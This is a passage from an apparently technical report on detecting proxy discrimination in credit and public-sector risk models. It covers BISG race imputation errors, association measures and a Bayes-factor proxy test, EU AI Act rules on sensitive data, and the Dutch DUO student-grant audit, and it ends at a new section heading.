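The measured gap is 13 points instead of 20. Greenwald and colleagues found a similar understatement in applications to an online marketplace for small-business loans. The approval gap between Black and other applicants was 1.3 percentage points when they used BISG, but 2.3 points when they classified applicants from their LinkedIn photographs, a method that agreed much better with self-reports. BISG understated the gap by 43%. They could match photographs to only a small share of applicants, so the exact figure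 may not hold elsewhere.

They suggest that regulation could contribute to the error. A lender that knows its regulator uses BISG can improve its figures by approving more people whom BISG labels Black, whether or not they are Black. The measured gap in approval rates would then close faster than the real one.

Errors can also exaggerate a gap. Xin and colleagues attached average car-insurance prices to their North Carolina voters. By self-reported race, Black voters faced prices $2.66 a month higher than White voters. Mixing the groups alone would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the gap by estimated race was $3.42, probably because both the prices and the race estimates depended on ZIP code. White people in mostly Black areas were more likely to be labelled Black, and the high prices in those areas then raised the average for the Black group. The effect is especially strong in this design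 because prices varied only by ZIP code, age and sex. A study for a lenders' trade group, reported by the magazine F&I and Showroom, found that the gap in interest costs for Black borrowers was exaggerated by 87%. The trade group had an obvious interest in that result, but the direction of the error is credible.

McCartan and colleagues show that the standard calculation is free of this bias only if the outcome is unrelated to race among people with the same surname, address and other recorded characteristics. A lender that treats Black and White neighbours called Smith differently would violate this condition, yet that may be the discrimination an investigator is looking for. Their alternative method assumes that surname has no effect on the outcome once race, location and the other recorded facts are known. That is often easier to believe, though it would fail if loan officers reacted to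 the names themselves. Another response, which Xin and colleagues attribute to Kallus and colleagues, is to report the range of gaps consistent with the data instead of a single figure.

### Why a real proxy can pass a test on imputed data

The same mixing affects the search for proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) analyses a test that flags a variable if group members make up at least a set share of the people with any one of its values. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending company with patents pending on the method, but the algebra is easy to check.

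Suppose half the population belongs to the group, and the imputation gives members an average probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. If 95% of the people with some value of a variable are members, their average estimate is

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

With a threshold of 0.95, the variable passes although it reveals membership almost perfectly.

This happens even when the imputation is calibrated, so that its average estimate equals the group's true share of the population. Call that share π, the true share at one value of the variable *p*, and the average estimates for members and non-members μ₁ and μ₀. If the imputation is calibrated, then

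estimated share = π + (μ₁ − μ₀)(*p* − π)

Since μ₁ − μ₀ is less than 1 for any imperfect imputation, every share moves towards the population average. If the probabilities are accurate at every level, μ₁ − μ₀ equals the square of their correlation with actual membership. The CFPB's correlation for Black applicants was 0.70, which gives a factor of about one half. In a population that is 6% Black, if 50% of the people who share a variable value are Black, the imputed share would be only about 28%.

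Sharma's remedy is to lower the threshold by the same amount. For an intended threshold *T*, the analyst uses

adjusted threshold = *T*μ₁ + (1 − *T*)μ₀

which turns 0.95 into 0.86 in the example. The analyst has to measure μ₁ and μ₀ on people whose group is known, and a small voluntary survey could supply them.

The correction assumes that, within each group, the imputation errs equally at every value of the variable. This assumption fails for ZIP code, because BISG uses location to make its estimates. It is also doubtful for income and anything else that differs between rich and poor areas, given the errors Greenwald and colleagues found. These are some of the variables a lender would most want to test. For ZIP code, census figures on who lives in each area are a more direct source, although applicants can differ from residents. In 2010, Hispanic people were 14% of US adults but 7% of mortgage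 applicants.

### Permission to use sensitive data under the EU AI Act

In Europe the main legal obstacle is privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and some other "special categories" unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not special categories, so bias by age or sex is easier to test for.

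Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The new article also covers providers of other AI systems and models, as well as deployers, the organisations that use them. These additional organisations may process sensitive data only to look for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination.

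In every case the processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the organisation applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other direct identifiers.
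- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data were not enough.

The first condition seems to favour using totals from a statistics office where available. The ban on sharing could make it hard to send sensitive records to a trusted third party under this article, so the third party may need a separate legal basis.

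Article 4a is a permission, and for the newly covered organisations it expressly creates no duty to test. The same law postponed the duty of providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers can rely on the permission before then to prepare. The rules could change again, because a linked proposal, the Data Omnibus, would amend several EU privacy laws, according to the European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026).

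The objection to obtaining this data is that thieves could steal a file of people's ethnicity or health, or the organisation could later use it to discriminate. When the amendment was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities listed the use of sensitive data for bias detection among their main concerns, according to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site. They supported the aim of making the AI Act workable but insisted that this must not weaken data protection.

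The conditions answer much of this objection. Deletion limits how long a thief has to steal the file, and restricted access keeps it away from the people who decide on loans or jobs. Without the data, the people concerned may also go on being refused loans because of a proxy that nobody can detect. But pseudonymised records can still identify someone with an unusual combination of characteristics, and outsiders cannot easily verify that an organisation has deleted its copies. Deletion also makes later checks harder, because a retrained model may pick up new proxies and the organisation would have to collect the data again to find them.

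## Finding proxies by expert review

The simplest way to look for proxies is to have people who know the field review a model's inputs and ask why each one is there. This doesn't require data on anyone's race or sex, so it suits organisations that have none. The best evidence on how it works in practice comes from US lending. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside specialists and regulators. The interviewees included nobody from smaller lenders, and some may have described their employers too favourably.

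### How lenders review their variables

Nearly everyone at a regulated lender described a formal procedure for testing models for discrimination. Details varied, but a typical variable review has roughly these steps:

1. Rate the model's risk. Models that approve loans or set prices get the closest attention.
2. List every input. A useful inventory also gives each variable's source, its possible values and what a missing value means.
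3. Question each variable. Lenders ask whether it is a protected characteristic or an obvious stand-in for one, and whether it is "intuitively related to credit worthiness". They may also measure its correlation with protected characteristics.
4. Sort the variables into lists. Green variables have a clear and defensible link to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and the lender bans red ones.
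5. Record the reasons, so that a regulator or a later reviewer can check them.

An invented lender's list might look like this:

| Variable | List | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | Green | Direct evidence of how the applicant handles debt |
| Length of credit history | Yellow | Predicts repayment, but partly as a proxy for age |
| Postcode | Yellow | May reflect local job losses, but reveals ethnicity in segregated cities |
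| Preferred language | Red | No clear link to repayment, and a strong link to national origin |
| First name | Red | No plausible link to repayment except through age, sex or ethnicity |

*Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models*, by the lending company Upstart, shows why first names are a problem. A model might learn that people called James and Mary repay less often than people called Michael and Jessica. James and Mary were the most common names in the 1950s, and Michael and Jessica in the 1990s, so the model has probably learned to use age. A person can quickly spot the link to age, but the model has only the pattern between names and repayment.

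Reviewers usually come from two separate teams, the modellers who build the system and the compliance team that checks it. At many of the lenders in the interviews, only the compliance team could see data on race and sex, because the lender didn't want modellers to use it. One engineer said that modellers whose system failed a test were told to change it but weren't shown the analysis. This arrangement is poor for reviewing variables, because the modellers often know best where a column came from. Borrowers do not appear in Black and colleagues' account, although they may know things that staff do not, such as why people in their situation move house often.

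Lenders largely decide for themselves how strong a correlation must be to put a variable on the yellow or red list. Sharma calls this part of the review "ad hoc". One lawyer complained to Black and colleagues that regulators give "no concrete, crispy, guidance" on tests for unequal outcomes. None of the people interviewed cited an official threshold for proxies either.

Familiar variables also tend to receive less scrutiny. Another lawyer's firm saw little value in statistical tests when a model used only ordinary credit data, partly because the firm wasn't sure what it would change in response. An engineer reported that tests of credit models mostly covered race and sex, because regulators seemed satisfied with that. If a model produces unequal outcomes, lenders often prepare a memo for the regulator listing the model's variables, the test results and any fairer alternatives they rejected.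 Several participants thought such documents served mainly to defend decisions the firm had already made.

### Drawing the reasoning as a diagram

A recorded reason such as "postcode reflects income" is hard to challenge, because it leaves out everything else that postcode might reflect. Reviewers can make the claim more precise by drawing a causal diagram. For a lender that uses income and postcode to predict default, a first version might have these arrows:

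- Race → income, because of discrimination in hiring and pay.
- Race → postcode, because of segregation.
- Income → postcode, because people live where they can afford to.
- Income → default, because a low income makes a loan harder to repay.
- Income → score and postcode → score, because the model uses both.

Leaving out an arrow is also a claim, and data can test some of these claims. This diagram has no arrow from postcode to default, so applicants with the same income should default at the same rate wherever they live. If 8% of those earning $40,000 default in one area and 12% in another, the diagram is incomplete. Reviewers might then debate whether to add local job losses, or family wealth, which past discrimination could have reduced.

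Reviewers also have to decide which paths from race to the score are acceptable. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus and colleagues use the label "resolving" as well as "proxy". A variable is resolving if reviewers accept that race may affect decisions through it.

The labels can support two different rules. What *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) calls the "benevolent viewpoint" accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy. The opposite rule, which *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) also describes, treats every path as suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable. If income is resolving and postcode is a proxy, the results are:

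| Path | Accept unless it passes through a proxy | Reject unless it passes through a resolving variable |
|---|---|---|
| Race → income → score | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Race → postcode → score | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Race → income → postcode → score | Unacceptable | Acceptable |

The rules disagree about people who live in cheaper areas because they earn less. Suppose the reviewers accept that path and object only to the direct effect of race on postcode. In a simple linear model, with an index that rates each postcode:

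postcode index = *c* × race + *d* × income + local conditions

score = *a* × income + *b* × postcode index

Substituting the first line into the second gives

score = (*a* + *bd*) × income + *bc* × race + *b* × local conditions

The unacceptable part is *bc* × race. The lender can remove it by dropping postcode, which sets *b* to zero. It can then give income more weight to make up for the lost income effect, but it still loses the information about local conditions. Alternatively, it can subtract *bc* × race from every score, which keeps that information but makes race an input. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* presents a similar choice in its linear example. According to Black and colleagues, many US lenders believe the law rules out the second option.

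### Whether reviewers agree

Two people can accept the same diagram and still label its variables differently. For example, someone who thinks racial pay gaps are themselves discrimination may refuse to call income a resolving variable.

Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 people about which facts an algorithm may fairly use to predict reoffending, and found considerable disagreement. They also asked about eight properties of each fact, including whether it was relevant, reliable and a matter of choice. They could predict from a person's answers, with more than 85% accuracy, whether that person would consider the fact fair to use. This suggests that a review should ask about such properties separately, because some disputes about fairness may be disputes about relevance or reliability, which evidence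 can help to settle.

The choice of reviewers probably matters too. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), by some of the same researchers, found that people's political views and personal experience of the bail system affected which facts they thought an algorithm could fairly use in bail decisions. Both studies asked members of the public about criminal justice, so the level of agreement among lending specialists might be different.

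### The Dutch student-grant profile

The Dutch education agency, DUO, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a hand-made formula to decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming to have moved out. The formula had no machine learning in it and used only a few variables. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give it as:

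risk score = education factor × (age and distance points + registration adjustment)

Students got more points if they were younger when they registered at a new address or if they lived closer to their parents. Their points were then multiplied by an education factor, which was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher vocational levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. For example, a 21-year-old living 3 km from their parents had 65 points before the education factor was applied, and so scored 78 in the lowest vocational levels but 52 at university. DUO classed scores of 60 or more as high risk, so the type of education alone could change a student's risk category.

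Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report by a foundation that DUO hired to examine the system, traces the profile to a pilot project and workshops around 2010. Officials and municipal investigators chose the criteria from experience, common sense and patterns they noticed in lists of students. DUO then set the weights using data on 934 students, but kept no adequate record of its method or of how it had chosen the students. If the students came from earlier targeted checks, the weights would have reproduced any bias in those checks. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that DUO already knew in 2010 that its staff mainly chose vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for home visits, and that it did not re-examine the profile.

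The criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court judgments. Algorithm Audit found no sign that members of parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about bias in them. After a scandal over childcare benefits, DUO checked whether the profile discriminated directly and correctly concluded that it did not. DUO does not seem to have considered indirect discrimination.

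In 2023, journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whose lawyers were contesting DUO's accusations had a migration background, and DUO stopped using the profile. DUO's records did not include migration background, so the first audit could not test for this kind of bias. The auditors decided against using public statistics for each postcode, because students who live away from home may differ greatly from their neighbours.

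In May 2024 the national statistics office supplied what they needed, in the form of group totals that covered every combination of education, age and distance. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these to test each variable. About 22% of the 248,650 grant recipients in 2014 had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent had been born outside Europe. Their share varied widely:

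| Variable | Higher scores for | Students with a non-European background | Effect on this group's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Vocational students | 63% in the lowest vocational levels, 13% at university | Raised them |
| Distance | Students near their parents | Over 40% within 1 km, 11% beyond 50 km | Raised them |
| Age | Younger students | 43% among those aged 25 to 50, much lower among younger students | Lowered them |

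The effect of age was too weak to cancel the other two. In 2014, students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to fall into a high-risk category. Staff then selected them for a check 6.2 times as often, and they were 3.0 times as likely to receive a home visit that found no misuse.

The formula accounts for only part of the disparity. Even among students it rated as high risk, staff selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often. The auditors did not establish why, and they found no evidence of prejudice by individual officials. One likely reason is that staff had instructions to look for students registered near their parents, so distance counted twice. Students in the same postcode as their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. A review limited to the formula's variables would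 have missed this second use of distance.

A broad comparison can conceal a problem, as it did in the 2019 data. Students with a non-European background got high-risk ratings at 0.9 times the rate of students of Dutch origin. But many refugees and other migrants had no parental address in DUO's records, and the formula gave anyone with an unknown distance a score of zero. Dutch-born children of non-European migrants were still overrepresented in the high-risk categories, and staff still selected students with a non-European background for checks 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

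DUO had considered the system effective, and its checks did find misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014, compared with 3.6% in a random sample. But the higher rate resulted from the whole process, including the choices staff made, so it does not show that each variable was justified. The random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017 supported using some of the distance bands, but they did not consistently support using education and did not support using age at all. Together they contained only about 25 cases of misuse, too few to determine whether students with a migration background broke the rules more often.

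DUO's director-general and the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. Holstege and colleagues report that the government later announced a €61 million compensation plan and that the formula had scored more than 350,000 students. In November the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had violated the GDPR, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, a legal news item. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) also objected to the extra suspicion of vocational students. Education level is not a legally protected characteristic, so a search for proxies alone might not have led to that objection.

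### What reviewers notice and what they miss

DUO's experts knew about fraud, but nobody seems to have asked them which groups the criteria would affect. Given that question, reviewers could have found much of the problem without statistics. They could reasonably have defended using distance from home, since it is easier to pretend to have moved out when the new address is nearby, but they would have struggled to explain why a vocational student should score 50% higher than a university student of the same age at the same distance. Human reviewers are good at finding proxies because they can ask what a variable means, whether there is a sound reason to use it, and what history lies behind it.

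Expert reviewers are much worse at noticing combinations of variables. In 2014, how far students in the lowest vocational levels lived from their parents was almost unrelated to their migration background. Of those living within 1 km, 57.5% had a non-European background, compared with 53.5% of those living farthest away. The relationship was considerably stronger among university students. A reviewer who considered distance alone would have had no reason to expect this difference.

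Rare values are also easy to overlook. "Distance to parents" sounds harmless until someone asks who has an unknown distance.

The number of variables also limits expert review. DUO's three main criteria form only three pairs, but a model with 1,000 inputs has 499,500. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need about two working weeks for the individual variables and around 20 years for the pairs.

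## Testing variables one at a time

If an organisation has data on who belongs to which group, a computer can check 1,000 variables in seconds. The usual method is to score each variable by its association with group membership and send every variable above some cut-off to a reviewer. The choice of score matters a lot, because most of the common ones are averages over the whole population and can understate how much a particular value reveals, as the overall score did for "husband" and "wife" in the Adult data.

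*Mining for Proxies in Machine Learning Systems*, a blog post by the software company Arthur, gives the example of a column that records whether someone is pregnant. If 200 of 10,000 people are pregnant and half of the 10,000 are women, the correlation between pregnancy and sex is only 0.14.

The same problem arises in an invented case where 2,000 of 10,000 loan applicants belong to a protected group. One small credit union serves 100 of the applicants, and 85 of those are in the group.

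| | In the group | Not in the group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the credit union | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Does not use it | 1,915 | 7,985 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

### Four measures of association

Pearson correlation is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. If an analyst codes group membership as 1 or 0, the formula becomes

*r* = (members' average − others' average) / *s* × √(π(1 − π))

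where *s* is the variable's standard deviation across everyone and π is the group's share of the population. The credit union has a correlation of 0.16 with the group. A common starting point is to flag variables above 0.3, so it would pass.

The formula also shows that correlation compares only the two averages, so it can miss other differences between the groups. If group members cluster around middle incomes and everyone else is richer or poorer, the averages may be equal and the correlation zero. *FairTest* (2015), which describes a tool for finding unwanted associations, accordingly lists correlation as a measure of linear dependence only.

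Cramér's V is designed for categories such as occupation. It compares the number of people in each cell of a table with the number expected if the variable and the group were unrelated:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

V = √(χ² / (*n* × (*k* − 1)))

Here *n* is the number of people and *k* is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. V runs from 0 to 1. If being a customer of the credit union were unrelated to being in the group, about 20 of its 100 customers would be in the group, but 85 are. V is still only 0.16, because for two yes/no variables it always equals the size of the correlation.

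V can also be too high. Suppose 10,000 people live in 1,000 postcodes and postcode has nothing to do with group membership. Random variation alone gives a V of about 0.32, which exceeds the 0.3 cut-off unless the analyst corrects for the number of categories.

Mutual information measures how much knowing the variable reduces uncertainty about the group:

MI = sum over all cells of *p*(*x*, *z*) × ln[*p*(*x*, *z*) / (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*z*))]

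In this formula, *p*(*x*, *z*) is the share of people who have value *x* and are in group *z*, and *p*(*x*) and *p*(*z*) are the overall shares. Unlike correlation, the measure can detect relationships of any shape. But it weights each combination of value and group by the number of people in it, so rare values contribute little. It also gives one figure for the whole variable, without showing which value reveals which group.

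The scale of MI is also hard to interpret. In the example, MI is 0.0099, which is 2% of the total uncertainty about group membership. *FairTest* instead divides MI by the uncertainty about group membership or about the variable, whichever is smaller, which gives 18%. An analyst who borrows a cut-off has to check which version it was meant for.

For a yes/no variable, the AUC for predicting group membership is

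AUC = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*)

where *a* is the share of members who have the value and *b* is the share of non-members who do. Only 4.25% of members use the credit union, so most pairs of people tie and the AUC is 0.52, barely better than guessing. For a numeric variable, AUC also depends on the ranking. If the analyst simply ranks people from lowest to highest, a cluster of members in the middle will hardly affect it. Weerts and colleagues suggest predicting the group with the same kind of model that the organisation uses for its decisions, which can pick up such a cluster if the deployed model can.

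Rare values remain a problem even with a better model, because these measures have a ceiling:

| Measure | 85 of the 100 customers in the group | All 100 in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Cramér's V | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Uncertainty about the group removed | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| AUC | 0.520 | 0.525 |

This credit union has too few customers for a correlation cut-off of 0.3 to flag it, even if every customer were in the group. If the group makes up 20% of the population, a value that only group members have must be shared by at least 2.2% of the population for the correlation to reach 0.3.

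The same weakness affects a measure used in one of the few public reviews of a working credit model. In 2020 two advocacy groups raised concerns that Upstart's use of education data could disadvantage borrowers of colour, and the three parties agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) scored each input by its Information Value, which is normally calculated as

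IV = sum over regions of (*m* − *o*) × ln(*m*/*o*)

where *m* is the share of group members who fall in a region of the variable and *o* is the share of everyone else. The monitor planned to investigate any variable above 0.3. For race and national origin, all of them scored below 0.1, so it stopped there.

That is decent evidence against any strong and widespread single proxy for race, but much weaker evidence against proxies that apply to few people. The credit union has an Information Value of only 0.13. If 50 people shared a value and 45 of them were in the group, the figure would be 0.08. The monitor itself noted that its method would also miss any proxies formed by variables combining inside the model.

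### The distributional proxy test

Sharma's paper of November 2026 proposes a test based on a variable's most revealing value instead of its average. It works as follows:

1. Split the variable into regions. Each category is a region, and a numeric variable might have ten regions with equal numbers of people.
2. Calculate the group's share of the people in each region.
3. Take the highest share.
4. Flag the variable if that share is at least a threshold *T*.

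The threshold is

*T* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π)

Here π is again the group's overall share, and *B*, the Bayes factor, is the required strength of evidence, measured by how many times more common a region must be among group members than among everyone else. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of membership before seeing the evidence by the Bayes factor.

In the example, the credit union has 4.25% of group members as customers and 0.1875% of non-members, so the Bayes factor is about 22.7. The odds that a random applicant is in the group are 1 to 4. Multiplying by 22.7 gives odds of about 5.7 to 1 for a customer of the credit union, which is the same as 85 out of 100. If the organisation requires *B* = 19, then

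*T* = (19 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 19 × 0.2) = 3.8 / 4.6 = 0.826

The share of 0.85 is higher, so the test flags the variable that the other measures missed.

A simpler rule would flag any region where members make up 95%. Sharma's objection is that this requires very different amounts of evidence for different groups. For a group that is half the population it requires a Bayes factor of 19, but for a group of 3% it requires 614, so hardly any variable would ever count as a proxy for a small minority. Fixing *B* at 19 makes the threshold vary instead:

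| Group's share of the population | Share of a region needed for a flag |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 3% | 37% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 80% | 99% |

As the top row shows, the test can flag a value even if 84% of the people who have it are outside the group. Having the value therefore doesn't mean that someone is probably a member. But if a lender refused everyone with that value, members would be 19 times as likely as others to lose a loan because of it. Whether the value "reveals" the group depends on whether the concern is identifying individuals or treating the group differently. For discrimination, the second seems more important.

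The test is less sensitive to values that group members rarely have. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population but only 2% of the people with some value. Rewarding that value would strongly favour non-members, but the test would not flag it. Non-members, who are 80% of the population, make up 98% of the people with that value, just under the 98.7% needed for a flag.

### How well it worked on synthetic data

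Sharma compared the test with other measures on artificial data, where the true relationship was known. Each dataset had 10,000 records and a group that made up 20% of them, and the test used ten regions for numeric variables. In one variable, the group's share rose steadily from low values to high ones. In another, the share was high in one tenth of the records, near the middle, and low everywhere else. A third was a yes/no variable, and only 1% of people had the revealing value. Each proxy's strength is the Bayes factor in its most revealing region.

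| Variable | Strength | Test statistic | Correlation | Cramér's V | Mutual information | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 2 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.014 | 0.62 |
| Steady rise | 100 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.315 | 0.97 |
| Local pocket | 100 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.147 | 0.52 |
| Rare value | 100 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.51 |

The best argument for the new test comes from comparing the first and last rows. A weak, steady relationship and a rare value that almost proves membership both have mutual information of 0.014, so no cut-off on that measure could flag one without the other. The new test gives them statistics of 0.31 and 0.92.

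Sharma concludes that the average measures fail to identify local pockets, but Cramér's V was 0.61, which would exceed most cut-offs. The AUC was 0.52 partly because people were ranked by the variable's raw value. Ranking the ten regions by their share of group members would give an AUC of about 0.74.

Upstart, the online lender that employs Sharma, funded the research, and Sharma designed the artificial variables, so independent tests on real lending data would be valuable. But the result for rare values is hard to dispute because it follows from arithmetic that anyone can repeat.

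The test also misses proxies near its threshold. At a strength of 19, the average statistics for the three variables were 0.81, 0.78 and 0.74, all below 0.826. At a strength of 40, all three were above 0.826.

### Region size, chance and small groups

For a numeric variable, the result depends on how finely the analyst divides its range. With a single region, the highest share is the group's overall share, but with one person per region it is 100%, so the test flags everything.

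Suppose 200 of the 10,000 applicants fall in a narrow band of incomes, and all 200 belong to the group. With ten regions of 1,000, the band shares a region with 800 other people, and group members make up about 35% of that region. With fifty regions of 200, the share reaches 100% only if a region's boundaries match the band. If a boundary cuts the band in half, each half shares a region with 100 other people and the share is about 59%, so the test misses the band again. Sharma suggests that rolling windows, which slide along the sorted records, would avoid this problem, but they create thousands of overlapping regions to test.

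Splitting a variable into more regions makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a meaningless variable is split into 2,000 regions of five people each. A region reaches the threshold only if all five people are in the group, which has a 1 in 3,125 chance of happening. Across 2,000 regions, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 47%. With ten regions of 1,000 people each, it is practically zero.

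Sharma recommends allowing for this uncertainty by replacing the observed share with a cautious estimate, one that the true share has a 95% chance of exceeding. For 85 people out of 100, the estimate is about 0.78, which is below 0.826, so the credit union now passes. To be flagged, it would need 89 group members among its 100 customers, or the same 85% share in a sample ten times as large. A reviewer should probably look at such a case anyway, because the data leave almost no doubt that the credit union's share of group members is unusually high, even though there is real doubt about whether it is above 82.6%.

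The cautious estimate deals with one region at a time, but a lender with 1,000 variables, ten regions in each and five groups makes 50,000 comparisons, so some flags may be false. Researchers who look for groups that a model treats badly have the same problem. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) addresses it with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method that limits the expected proportion of flags that are false.

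The analyst first calculates a p-value for each comparison. For a proxy test, this is the chance of seeing a share at least this high if the true share were only *T*. The analyst then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The procedure flags everything up to the last p-value within its limit. With ten comparisons and p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03 and six larger than 0.05, it flags three, while a plain 5% rule would flag four.

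According to *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), the procedure is valid in large samples if the groups do not overlap, or if they overlap but the outcome is binary. Group membership is binary, which suggests the procedure could also work for rolling windows. When the number of possible groups is unlimited, the paper recommends choosing candidates with half of the data and testing them on the other half.

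A stricter rule raises fewer false flags but misses more real problems. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) therefore measures both kinds of error in simulations that divide 1,000 people into 26 intervals of about 38 each.

In very small regions, even an extreme result may not be enough evidence. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how large a disparity must be, given a group's size, to count as evidence, and notes that a group of only a few people may never provide enough. Similarly, in the proxy test with *B* = 19 and a group that makes up 20% of the population, a region needs at least ten people, all of them in the group, before the cautious estimate reaches the threshold.

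For rarer groups, the opposite problem arises. If a group makes up 3% of applicants, two people are enough to trigger a flag if both are members. A lender whose data listed 10,000 employers with two applicants each would flag about nine of them by chance. A minimum region size prevents this (Sharma used 30 in one analysis), but it also leaves the smallest communities unchecked.

In the Adult dataset, all 23 people born in Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. Weerts and colleagues question the statistical significance of this result because there were so few people. But only about 3% of the whole dataset belonged to that racial group, so chance is a poor explanation. Having only 23 people is a better reason to doubt the exact share than to ignore the link between birthplace and race.

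### Who decides how much evidence is enough

Sharma leaves the choice of *B* to the organisation running the test. A *B* of 19 gives a 95% threshold for a group that makes up half the population, but no law requires that value. Lowering *B* from 19 to 3 reduces the threshold for a group that makes up 20% of the population from 83% to 43%.

The same paper uses *B* = 3 in an experiment with Californian census data. Lacking a high-school diploma counted as a proxy for belonging to "some other race" at that threshold, with a Bayes factor of 3.2, which would have been far too low at *B* = 19.

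Sharma suggests calculating the Bayes factors of variables that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, and using them as reference points. An organisation could also set two cutoffs and sort variables into low, medium and high risk. Reference points make the choice of cutoff less arbitrary, but they also turn existing practice into the standard. If credit scores had a high Bayes factor, a new variable that revealed race just as well would pass, even though nobody had justified using either one.

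Lenders also have an interest in a high *B*, because it leaves them more variables to use. Black and colleagues found a similar conflict over how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model. Fair-lending staff and modellers had to "hash it out", the business side had the final say, and some interviewees wanted regulators to set a number. Sharma acknowledges that the paper takes a lender's perspective and does not directly represent applicants. At a minimum, someone outside the modelling team should set *B* before seeing which variables it would flag.

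### What a flag leaves open

The test uses neither the model nor the target, so a flag shows only that a variable could act as a proxy. Sharma treats leaving out the target as an advantage, because a variable's result then stays the same across prediction tasks. But without the target, the test cannot show whether the variable has a legitimate use.

Reviewers also need to ask why the association exists, which matters for the "but for" question in European direct-discrimination law. Weerts and colleagues point out that "husband" is a gendered word, so a man recorded as a husband would have had a different entry if he had been a woman. It is much less clear that someone born in Laos would have been born elsewhere but for their race.

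In its third report, in 2022, Upstart's monitor, Relman Colfax, found several variables above its 0.3 cut-off for predicting whether a borrower was 62 or older. It then trained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without those variables, much as the Federal Reserve had re-estimated its model on white borrowers alone. Removing the variables still reduced performance by a small but statistically significant amount in at least one of the two groups, so the monitor concluded that they were not solely proxies for age.

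The monitor nevertheless recommended limiting the detail the model receives about one of the variables, the year of an applicant's most recent degree, because unconventional variables attract more suspicion. Upstart accepted the recommendation and adopted a proxy test based on the monitor's, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024).

The follow-up was a sensible but incomplete check. The monitor defines a close proxy as a variable whose predictive value comes "solely or largely" from its correlation with a protected characteristic. A small effect within an age group rules out "solely", but the variable's predictive value could still come largely from that correlation.

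*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a draft Colorado insurance regulation with a procedure that comes closer to measuring this. The insurer fits two models of the outcome, one with the protected characteristic and one without, and compares the weights on its unconventional variables. The Federal Trade Commission used the same logic in 2007 to study credit-based scores in car insurance. In the earlier example, postcode appeared to change repayment by 16 points, and adding the group to the model would reduce that effect to 10. Just over a third of postcode's apparent effect therefore came from its link with the group, and reviewers can debate whether that is too much.

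## Searching a database automatically, and how this compares with expert review

Tests of single variables miss proxies that exist only in combination, and a model with 1,000 inputs has far too many combinations to check by hand. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination aware data mining*, proposed having a computer search them. Their method, discrimination discovery, searches an organisation's past decisions for situations in which a protected group fared much worse than others.

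### Mining rules from past decisions

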